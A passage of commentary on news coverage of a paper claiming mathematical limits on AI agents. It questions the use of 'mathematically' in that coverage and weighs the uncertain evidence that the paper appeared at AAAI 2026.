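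The word "mathematically" is accurate for the time hierarchy theorem, which nobody disputes, but misleading for the claim about agents, because that claim depends on treating one pass through a model as a whole answer. Reporters can't be expected to find that assumption in a day or two, but they could ask a complexity theorist which part of the argument is proved.

Coverage that month also described the paper as not peer reviewed, which may have been out of date. *Hallucination Detection*, a page on an independent site that summarises papers, lists the paper under AAAI 2026, a large AI conference held that January. The listing isn't confirmation from the organisers and doesn't show what kind of review the paper received. Acceptance to the main technical track would mean considerably more than acceptance to a workshop or student programme, but neither would fix the flaws in the paper's argument.
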